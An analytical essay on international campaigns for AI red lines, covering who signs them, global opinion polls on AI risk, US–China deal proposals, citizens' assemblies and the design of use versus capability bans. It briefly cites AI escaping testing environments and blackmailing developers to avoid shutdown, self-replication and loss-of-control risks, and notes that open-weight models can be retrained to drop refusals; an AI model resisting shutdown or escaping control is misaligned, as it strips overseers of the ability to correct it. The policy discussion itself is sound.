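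This is a fast way to build a coalition, and speed mattered because the Security Council was about to meet. But it favours leaders who already know and trust each other. Other diplomatic contacts may have helped a little. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia all held elected seats on the Security Council at the time, so their governments were already preparing positions on AI. A prime minister whose country had no seat, or who did not know Støre personally, would more likely have learned of the call from the news.

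The Red Lines organisers had more time. Some of the French team thought they could finish within ten days of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the project took until September. The organisers review each submission before publishing it. Their requirement of "significant standing" looks like an obvious cause of the shortage of Southern names, since Nobel Prizes and senior university posts are concentrated in rich countries. Santos and Ressa are the only Nobel or Turing laureates from the G77 on the list, and both won the Nobel Peace Prize.

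The counts suggest, though, that a demand for eminence is not the main obstacle to signatories from the South. The G77's share is higher among the 65 most prominent signatories than among the 227 others. It is higher still among former leaders and ministers, since every country has some. Santos, Sagasti and Béliz are three of the eleven whom the campaign advertises. A few more names would change these percentages.

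Professional networks explain the longer list better. Of its 227 signatories, 38 worked at Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, nearly three times as many as came from all G77 countries outside China. Most of the rest are European and North American academics or leaders of AI safety groups, whom the organisers would meet through their work. Signatures from laboratory employees are valuable to a campaign to restrain the laboratories, and they also show how far an invitation spreads when colleagues pass it on. Networks may have worked the same way within Nigeria, where two of the four signatories held posts in education ministries, one federal and one in Lagos.

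Between October 2025 and early 2026 the organisers held six workshops in five countries. The first was in New York, alongside the UN General Assembly, and the second was in London, with 76 experts from 16 countries. The others were in Singapore during a large AI research conference, in Delhi during the Indian government's summit, and twice in Paris. Only the Singapore and Delhi workshops were in G77 countries, and none was in Africa or Latin America.

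A small nonprofit can save a lot of money by attaching a workshop to an existing event, but the participants then come from that event's guests, who can afford the flight and get the visa. The campaign names seven national governments whose representatives took part: Brazil, Britain, Canada, Denmark, India, Japan and Singapore. Three of the seven are G77 members, a higher share than on any of the signature lists, and two of those three had a workshop in their own country. A meeting in Nairobi or Bogotá would be a cheap way to test whether location affects who takes part.

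The organisers report that the same six areas of risk, from loss of control to children's safety, emerged independently at every workshop. This is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it sounds, because the same campaign organised all six workshops, two of them in the same city.

The campaign wrote its call and sign-up form in English, but this doesn't seem to have strongly favoured people from English-speaking countries. Of the 21 G77 individuals, 12 come from countries where English is an official language, which is close to what chance would produce, since about half the G77's people outside China live in such countries. French-speaking Africa is more clearly underrepresented. The Senegalese judge is its only representative among the 292, although a French organisation manages the campaign.

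The organisers also worded the call to attract signatories. They debated whether to mention extinction and decided not to build the message around it, because they believed most of the heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Advisers and early signatories had told them that policymakers and the public would find this more concrete. The call also mentions mass unemployment, disinformation and systematic human rights violations. Some supporters who think extinction is the real issue said they were disappointed.

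That wording probably made signing easier for a group like Gambia Participates, which works on corruption and elections, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody tried a version with the word "extinction" on a comparable group. The organisers were worried about politicians and institutions in general, not about developing countries in particular.

Finland and Norway made a more direct appeal to developing countries. Their call asks governments to act "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and to ensure that countries in all regions have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. This wording addresses the complaints that Dar and Mottley would make later that week. The appeal won signatures from Kenya and South Africa but not from Pakistan or Barbados, perhaps because the call promises no money, models or computing power.

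## What people in developing countries think about AI risk

The Kenyan president's signature on Finland and Norway's call is weak evidence of what Kenyans want. In spring 2025, only 12 per cent of Kenyan adults and 14 per cent of Indian adults had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in France, Germany, Japan and the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025).

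Critics of the campaigns often say that fear of an AI catastrophe is a rich-country preoccupation, while campaigners often say that people everywhere want limits. Surveys could test both claims, but pollsters have mostly asked how people feel about AI in general, less often whether they want it regulated, and hardly ever whether they expect a catastrophe. A student in Lagos can love chatbots and still want strict laws for the companies that make them, so answers to one question don't reliably predict answers to the others.

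### Excitement and concern

In September 2026, the American pollsters Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, five days apart, with nearly opposite headlines. Pew's was *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), and Gallup's was *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). In Pew's survey, Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned about AI (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). In Gallup's, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026).

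Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country, 41 per cent chose "equally both" and 37 per cent were mainly concerned. Someone who likes AI overall but has some worries can choose "equally both" and so not be counted as excited. Gallup also asked some of its questions only of people who had heard of AI.

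The American results are more consistent. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them, although offering a middle option reduced the positive share, to 9 per cent in two surveys. In much of the rest of the world, the balance seems to depend on who is asking and how, so a campaigner who cites only Pew or a company that cites only Gallup is giving a one-sided picture.

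Both organisations found more worry in richer countries, though with large exceptions. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent were mainly concerned about AI and 16 per cent were mainly excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, as many as in the United States or Italy, while only 16 per cent of people in South Korea, a rich country, were mainly concerned.

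Ipsos, a French polling company, asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited and, separately, whether these make them nervous. The 2025 round covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The regional results for 2026 come from Ipsos (2026). The last column is calculated from the two shares, which must overlap if they add up to more than 100 per cent.

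| Region | Excited | Nervous | Must feel both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% | at least 16% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% | at least 3% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% | – |
| North America | 29% | 65% | – |

People in Asia were about as nervous about AI as Europeans but much more excited, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that the nervous and the excited are often the same people. The Asian figure combines Japan and Australia with India and Indonesia, so Latin America is the better test of Southern opinion, and its nervousness was only three points below Europe's. The usual picture of a hopeful South and a fearful North is therefore much more accurate about excitement than about fear.

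### Fear for jobs

Surveys about work conflict even more. In 2026 Pew asked people whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. In the median country, 46 per cent expected fewer jobs and 9 per cent expected more. People in poorer countries were less pessimistic. In Nigeria, 27 per cent expected more jobs and 26 per cent expected fewer, a difference within sampling error.

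Another survey found the reverse, with concern highest in low-income economies. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports net concern (the share of people who are worried minus the share who are not) of +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and -20 in high-income ones. The Philippines had the highest score, +61, followed by India at +40, while Estonia, Sweden and Norway were all below -40. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) describes a 29-country academic survey from 2024 in which Filipinos were also the most concerned, whether about jobs, driverless cars or robotic surgery.

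Yet in Pew's survey more Filipinos answered "not sure" than predicted job losses. The most likely explanation is that Pew asked for a forecast, while the other surveys asked about worry. A call centre worker in Manila may be frightened because they have no idea what will happen to employment by 2046. TechSpot adds that in many middle-income countries, richer and better educated people are more likely to expect losses, largely because poorer people are unsure. So some of what looks like calm in Pew's results for poorer countries is uncertainty.

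### Loss of control and superintelligence

A June 2026 poll by the research company Public First comes closest to measuring concern about AI catastrophe in developing countries. It covered 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with unemployment and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

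The fear that AI "takes control" is on a list pooled from 15 countries, so it is probably not limited to California and London. But a pooled list doesn't show that Nigerians share this fear as much as Britons do. GZERO Media also describes a growing gap between countries, with fears about office and entry-level jobs especially acute in advanced economies. "Takes control" is also vague, since some people who say it mean extinction and others probably mean automated decisions, such as a bank's computer refusing them a loan.

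Polls on superintelligence come mainly from rich countries. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a 2025 survey in which 64 per cent of American adults said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute, which sponsored the survey, campaigns for that policy, and "until proven safe" is easy to agree with when no downside to waiting is mentioned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans hold that view.

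Nobody seems to have published comparable polls for Nigeria, India or Bangladesh. The Statement on Superintelligence requires public buy-in, but its organisers have evidence about only one country, with about 4 per cent of the world's people.

### Support for regulation

The best evidence on attitudes to regulation comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries, mostly in late 2024. Seventy per cent said AI needs regulation, and 76 per cent expected international laws.

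People in emerging economies were also more likely to trust AI (about three in five, compared with two in five in advanced economies) and to report benefits from it (82 per cent, compared with 65 per cent), according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The "emerging" group does not match the Global South exactly, since it includes Poland and Hungary.

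Even regulation does not have majority support everywhere. In the same team's 2023 survey of 17 countries, majorities in Brazil and South Africa considered regulation necessary, but there was no such majority in India. India has more people than all of sub-Saharan Africa, so this exception complicates any claim to speak for the Global South.

Support for regulation also covers very different policies. In the 2025 study, 87 per cent wanted laws against misinformation made with AI, which would not restrict the training of frontier models. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit that runs regular international consultations on AI, asked more specifically about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Its paper *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that nearly half of the participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders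 primarily accountable.

People also differ on whom they trust to regulate AI. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate it effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. Among Indians, 89 per cent trusted their own country. Someone who trusts India to regulate AI could support strong national rules but oppose a limit on AI agreed between the United States and China, much as India's foreign minister does.

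A poll that Ipsos conducted for Google in autumn 2025 had results more favourable to the industry. Google reports that 74 per cent of respondents had confidence in technology companies to oversee AI. Google has an interest in that result, though people who trust companies can also want laws.

### Whether the answers move together

A 2026 survey of young adults suggests that excitement about AI, worry about it and support for rules are not a single attitude. The charity Restless Development and researchers at Makerere and Cambridge universities questioned 1,864 people aged 18 to 35, mostly in ten African and South Asian countries, including Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest. Nearly 80 per cent expected AI to improve education, according to allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026). In each country, between 32 and 50 per cent were concerned about its effect on their future income.

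Respondents who used AI more often worried more, especially about who owns their data and how powerful AI companies have become. Mental health was the only subject that worried non-users slightly more than daily users. Some respondents complained that the tools were "Americanised" or handled Shona and Luganda poorly. These concerns are about present harms, and they are closer to the demands of the Southern civil society coalitions than to the case for a pause.

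National averages hide most of the disagreement about AI, so any general claim about what "the Global South thinks" will be wrong about many people who live there. In the 29-country survey that Bautista and colleagues describe, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes. The rest was between people living in the same country. The questions were about jobs, cars and surgery, and opinions on catastrophe might divide differently.

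To find out whether Indians who fear an AI catastrophe are also the ones who want regulation, pollsters would have to ask the same people about both. They usually don't ask about catastrophe.

### Who gets asked

Online polls miss people who are offline. For the Google survey, Ipsos (2026) polled about 1,000 adults in each country through internet panels and "river sampling", which recruits people from websites they are visiting. Google reports that 69 per cent of Indians were more excited than concerned, although Pew's interviewers had found a few months earlier that most Indians knew little about AI. In the youth survey, two-thirds of respondents used AI every day, and they can hardly be typical of Africa, where most people are still offline.

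Online polls can greatly overstate excitement about AI in countries where most adults are offline. If 30 per cent of a country's adults are online, and 70 per cent of them are excited about AI compared with 20 per cent of the rest, an online poll will report 70 per cent when the true figure is 35 per cent. Online polls may also overstate worry, because people who know more about AI are also more likely to fear for jobs.

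Pew interviews people face to face in countries such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, so it can reach people who are not online. But some of them may not have heard of AI, and someone who first hears of it from the interviewer may give a different answer next month. When Gallup tested questions on people who knew of AI but did not use it, many gave reasoned answers. One Indian respondent explained that the tools improve with more training data. Gallup still wants to check how well such people understand the questions before it draws firm conclusions.

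Small samples are another problem. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues consulted more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. A single round has about 1,000 participants, or roughly 14 per country, which gives a margin of error of about 26 percentage points in each country. The rounds are useful for a rough global picture and for the reasons people give, but they can't measure opinion in a single country such as Kenya.

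Surveys of opinion on AI mostly leave out the poorest countries. Pew's 2026 survey covers only high- and middle-income countries, and just seven of the 25 countries in its 2025 survey belong to the G77. The UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries, chosen to represent different levels of development, in 36 languages. In the less developed ones, 70 per cent of respondents expected AI to raise productivity. The 2019 World Risk Poll covered 142 countries and included a question on whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm the respondent's country. About half of Latin Americans expected mostly harm, roughly the same share as in North America, but the poll took place three years before ChatGPT was released. Gallup is asking new questions about AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll.

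### What a campaign can claim

A campaign for AI limits can fairly say that most people surveyed across 47 countries wanted regulation, including international laws, as long as it mentions that the survey was online. It can also say that many people in Asia and Latin America like AI but are nervous about it, and that fear of losing control appears in polls that include developing countries.

Neither campaigners for limits on AI nor their opponents can say whether the Global South supports a pause, a capability ceiling or a ban on superintelligence. Enthusiasm for current chatbots does not show that people there oppose testing new ones. For now, campaigners who tell the UN that humanity wants superintelligence banned are relying mostly on the views of Americans.

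The missing poll would be fairly easy to design. Interviewers in a few countries, such as Nigeria, India and Brazil, could describe superintelligence in plain language, then ask how likely people think it is to cause a catastrophe and whether governments should ban it. They should ask the last question twice, the second time adding that a ban might delay cheaper medicines or better schools. If the poll left out that drawback, even a large majority for a ban would not persuade a minister who has asked for access to AI first.

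## Whether broad representation matters when few countries build frontier AI

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so some people may think that only those two countries' governments matter. Even a perfect poll of Nigerians and Indians would not sway someone who holds this view. On this view, an agreement between the two governments would remove most of the danger, and other countries could join later.

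### The case for a two-power deal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that campaigns to stop superintelligence. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing council. The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues think a coalition starting with the two powers "would likely be sufficient" to govern AI development everywhere, and that an agreement with fewer parties can change faster.

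The time saved could be considerable. Stokel-Walker recounts that the UN secretary-general convened an advisory body on AI in 2023 and that the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue in August 2025. The Dialogue did not meet until July 2026, and it can't make binding decisions.

Each additional government can also refuse. Suppose every government has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a clause, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is about 90 per cent with two governments and 36 per cent with twenty. Most treaties don't need everyone's agreement, but they do need the agreement of any government with a veto.

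Some subjects are also better discussed among a few countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended in July that the two countries share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. It also warned that learning to test for an ability can come close to learning to build it, which is a good reason not to discuss these tests in front of 193 delegations.

The best precedent is probably the 1963 ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on it in less than two weeks, and more than 100 countries signed within months. The 2025 South China Morning Post op-ed *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* predicted that "the rest of the world will follow" on AI too. But France and China never signed the 1963 treaty, and China tested its first bomb a year later.

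Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects even less consultation. Leicht thinks American politicians could soon constrain AI progress "deal with China or not", perhaps by shutting down a laboratory or banning new models.

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk but not to slow AI development. Before their September summit, the Center for American Progress urged them to discuss pacing and set up an emergency line for AI incidents (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

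Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

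Limiting talks to two parties does not guarantee speed. A 2024 meeting between the US and China in Geneva stalled because the political and technical delegates were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

### What the two powers need from other countries

A deal that relied on controlling chips would need at least five governments, because the United States and China do not control the whole supply chain for AI. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and two South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory they use. But the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are all rich, and none belongs to the G77.

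Developing countries have less to bargain with. Malaysia does about 13 per cent of the world's chip testing and packaging. Congo suspended cobalt exports in 2025, and prices more than doubled by the end of the year, but AI chips need very little cobalt. China dominates the supply of gallium and several other metals that chipmakers need. Many researchers in American laboratories grew up in India and other developing countries, but their home governments can't make them return.

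Developing countries matter much more as places where a developer could evade a deal. Scher and colleagues concede that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They expect a US–China deal without global enforcement to gain perhaps a couple of years before another developer caught up.

Breaking their proposed ceiling would also be cheap. An H100 at half its top speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so about 260 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in three months. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at $500,000, so 260 would cost about $8 million, which almost any government could afford. The resulting model would be far behind today's best, but better algorithms keep increasing what the same computing power can achieve.

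Companies already cross borders to get around controls. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI on American chips there.

Scher and colleagues would first offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, then threaten sanctions and visa bans, and finally disrupt dangerous projects. These measures might be enough against a small country. But the plan also requires inspectors with continuous access to the chips, and inspectors normally need the host country's permission. In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the Cuban missile crisis between themselves and agreed that UN inspectors would check that the missiles had been removed. Fidel Castro, whom they had not consulted, refused to admit the inspectors, so American forces had to count the missiles on the decks of departing ships.

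Developing countries have a different kind of influence through their votes at the UN. Even without China, the G77 has just over the two-thirds of General Assembly votes needed for important decisions. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed.

UN officials can also shape what campaigners ask for. In 2021 the UN human rights office, then led by the former Chilean president Michelle Bachelet, recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the office's report became a foundation for red-line campaigns. These efforts cannot force the United States or China to limit AI, because General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding and both countries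 can veto Security Council resolutions.

People also have a moral claim that does not depend on their government's leverage. About four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China. Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Such a broad vote is less absurd for decisions about a technology that could kill everyone, even if it sounds like a reason to abandon the principle in general.

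A defender of the two-power deal can answer that people in Lagos have no say in the AI race either, and that waiting for their consent would prolong it. This argument is persuasive for an emergency halt but much less so for rules that could last decades, because such rules also decide who gets the benefits. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to existing AI while banning new training above a computing ceiling. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computing power as that ceiling allows. American companies could therefore keep running models of that class while an Indian company could not legally train one in the same way, a disparity that Indian negotiators would probably have noticed.

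### Who may speak for people who did not elect them

Campaigners often speak for people nobody has consulted. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) argued that representation is always a claim that others can dispute, and that elections are only one basis for it. In his scheme, a *maker* tells an *audience* that a *subject* stands for an *object*, which is a picture of some real people, the *referent*. A member of parliament, for instance, may present themselves to voters as the embodiment of local interests.

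The scheme fits the AI companies' employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They are both the makers of the claim and its subject. The object is the "society at large" that they think may need more time, the referent is the eight billion people this phrase covers, and the audience is the US government. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That is true of very few countries, because most, like Bangladesh, have no frontier laboratory to slow.

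Saward uses the term "reading back" for people disputing a claim made about them. Dar did this when he told the Security Council that pacing must not become gatekeeping. Saward also warned that speaking for people can silence them by making their own presence seem unnecessary. But a claim can also help them, because people named by a campaign can object to how it described them.

This scheme is useful for analysing claims but offers little help in deciding which to accept. In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, Montanaro proposes standards. She calls unelected people "self-appointed representatives" if they claim to speak for others and the relevant decision-makers accept them in that role. The World Bank, for example, treated Oxfam as a representative of the world's poor in talks on debt relief. To judge whether such representation is democratic, Montanaro looks for ways other than elections for the people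 concerned to authorise their representatives and hold them to account. Without these, she warns, groups may serve their donors instead.

The employees' letter does badly by these standards. Officials may well have listened to the signatories as experts, but hardly as representatives of Bangladeshis, who could not authorise or reject them. Montanaro also worries about representatives who speak for people already well served by those in power, and few workers have better access to officials than employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Red Lines call does somewhat better because groups such as Paradigm Initiative work with some of the people concerned. Montanaro suggests that communities may care more about whether a representative talks to them and gets results than about whether the representative resembles them.

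Jennifer Rubenstein, another political theorist, thinks it is irrelevant that nobody elected Oxfam. In a 2014 article, she argued that critics should ask whether international NGOs misuse their power, not whether they are good representatives, because an organisation can do harm without claiming to speak for anyone. By that standard, the signatories of the employees' letter would misuse their influence over what officials worry about if they pressed for a rule that protected their employers from competitors. They asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, which seems a fairly modest use of power.

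Rubenstein's test is better for judging warnings from experts. If engineers report that a model is escaping their control, their nationality hardly matters. But campaigners who ask for a worldwide ban in humanity's name are claiming to represent humanity, so Montanaro's standards also apply to them. It is therefore fair to criticize the Red Lines call for its low signatory ratios, even if all its warnings are true.

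### Whether inclusion makes people accept decisions

A campaigner who cares only about results might still want broad participation if it made people more willing to accept a limit. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer studied this for environmental policy in 2013. In survey experiments, they varied what participants read about the role of civil society groups in global environmental governance. Participants judged the process more legitimate when these groups were involved.

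Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) found that people's confidence in international organisations was affected by how well the organisations performed as well as how they made decisions. Their survey experiment, run in four countries in different parts of the world, varied these qualities in descriptions of organisations working on economic, security and climate policy. Fewer of the qualities mattered for climate bodies than for economic ones, so the results may not fully apply to a future AI agency.

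People may care far more about getting the outcome they want than about how the decision is made. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments, some with invented scenarios and some with real decisions, on why people accept what public authorities decide. Fair procedures helped, but liking the outcome had by far the strongest influence. If this also holds between countries, guaranteeing Pakistanis affordable AI models would do more to win them over than giving Pakistan a seat at the talks.

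In an American experiment by Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo (2019), people read about a legislative committee, either all male or half female, that was deciding on penalties for sexual harassment. When the committee decided against women's interests, participants saw the decision as more legitimate if half the members were women. Adding Kenyans and Bangladeshis to a campaign to limit AI could similarly make a limit more acceptable even if it was bad for Kenya and Bangladesh.

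All these experiments measured the opinions of ordinary people, usually after they had read a short description. A government's decision to sign a treaty also depends on its officials, its allies and what it gets in return. The evidence makes it plausible that inclusion would increase support for AI limits, but not that inclusion could make up for bad terms.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

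Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI labs and governments. Such assemblies usually choose members by lottery, give them time to hear from experts, and ask them for recommendations.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to the "stag hunt" from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. If the stag is worth 3 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who stays alone gets nothing, then staying is the better choice when the chance that the other will stay is above one in three. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Each side would prefer a shared slowdown to racing, so each mainly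 needs assurance that the other will slow down too. Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness whom everyone finds credible, which rules out evaluators hired by the laboratories.

Only some of the reasons American officials have given fit this comparison. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in the Center for American Progress report. A hunter who fears being left alone would reason the same way. But Trump's stated aim is American "dominance". A country that would rather win the race than share a slowdown prefers the hare, and no assurance from a citizens' assembly would change that.

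In August, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a longer plan in three stages:

- Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI.
- Participants would discuss and revise the draft online in real time, with AI helping to run the discussions.
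- Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the text.

Some methods of consulting large numbers of people already work. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week, and a Meta forum in 2022 brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Tang describes an online deliberation with 44 tables of ten people, in which software summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet participants to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Each table could put forward only ideas that all ten people could accept.

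Choosing the members of a global assembly by lottery would largely fix the shortage of people from developing countries. An assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's population would have about 610 members from G77 countries other than China, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Members could also have time to learn about superintelligence before being asked about it, which ordinary polls rarely allow.

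The quick first stage would be much less representative because OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots in China and most Africans are offline. Landemore admits that the result would have limited legitimacy but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions. The models that summarise the answers could also add their own bias. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some were more secular or individualistic than any society.

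The constitution would not be binding either. Landemore expects it to gain influence slowly, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, and suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose preferential access to chips. That penalty would hurt Pakistan much more than the United States, which designs most of the chips, and Dar might call it another gate. Landemore also cites France's citizens' convention on climate as a tested model, but President Macron weakened or dropped many of its proposals after promising to pass them on "without filter".

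An assembly would be too slow to respond to an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that it instead decide beforehand what officials may do in one, and later judge whether they acted legitimately. An assembly could also help decide when there is enough "public buy-in" to end a ban on superintelligence. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, published recommendations in July for including citizens in the next UN Global Dialogue.

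Campaigners for AI limits might not like what citizens say. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* warns that AI safety would probably not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries, and that governments could later treat an early verdict as final. Organisers could put catastrophic risk on the agenda themselves, but then a small group, probably from rich countries, would again be choosing the topic.

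## Banning uses or capping capabilities

Any campaign to limit AI has to decide what to forbid, whether a few organisers or a citizens' assembly sets its agenda. A ban on mass surveillance would mainly restrict police forces and interior ministries, while a ban on superintelligence would restrict a few companies, so a government could reasonably vote for one and against the other.

### The campaign's examples

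The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* publish ten examples of what governments might prohibit. Six concern what people do with AI:

- letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- passing off an AI as a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or secretly manipulating minors
- manipulating large populations with AI that is more persuasive than human experts

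The other four concern how the systems behave:

- releasing, without controls, AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure
- deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction
- developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
- developing systems that nobody can immediately shut down if humans lose control of them

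Some of these lines are hybrids. The line on persuasion is listed as a limit on use, but it applies only to systems above a certain level of ability. Neither an ordinary propaganda bot nor a highly persuasive model that helped people stop smoking would break it. The line on weapons of mass destruction is listed under behaviour but prohibits only deployment, so a company could train such a model if it did not release it.

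The line on self-improvement has a large gap because it only prohibits self-improvement "without explicit human authorization". Leading companies already use AI to help build its successors, and they authorise this work themselves, so it would not break the rule. Anyone worried about runaway self-improvement would want the authorisation exception deleted.

A limit on behaviour is also weaker than a limit on capability. A behaviour rule would allow a model to contain the knowledge needed to design a pathogen as long as it always refused to help, while a capability rule would forbid the knowledge itself. The difference shrinks for open-weight models, because users with modest skills can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. For those models, a regulator who wants to prevent the behaviour may have to limit the capability.

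The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence is a pure capability limit. It has no exception for good uses, so it would apply to hospitals as well as armies. But regulators could not be sure that a system outperformed all humans until somebody had built it. They would need a limit that applied earlier, such as a ceiling on the computing power used in training, and a lower ceiling would restrict more ordinary AI. The low ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for example, would stop companies from training many useful models that are far from superintelligent.

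Human rights officials sometimes talk about capability too. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains for international red lines. He told the Human Rights Council that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

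### Who would have to change, pay and check

Bans on particular uses of AI fit easily into existing law. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, and many have courts that hear privacy complaints. In October 2021, Kenya's High Court stopped the rollout of a national digital identity card because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. That case did not concern AI, but a judge could stop police face recognition for the same reason without knowing how the model works.

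These bans would also bind the governments of developing countries. In 2019 the political scientist Steven Feldstein found that at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined were using AI for surveillance, and that rich democracies were among the major users. Researchers at Britain's Institute of Development Studies estimated in 2023 that Nigeria had spent at least $2.7 billion on surveillance technology over about a decade, though not all of it used AI. Under an effective ban on mass surveillance, Nigeria's security agencies would have to give up some of what they bought and foreign suppliers would lose contracts, but most Nigerians would probably be better off.

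Such a ban is hard to check. Police can use the same camera network to find a lost child or follow an opposition politician, so an inspector would need continual access to their records. A ban on autonomous weapons is even harder to check, because a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting.

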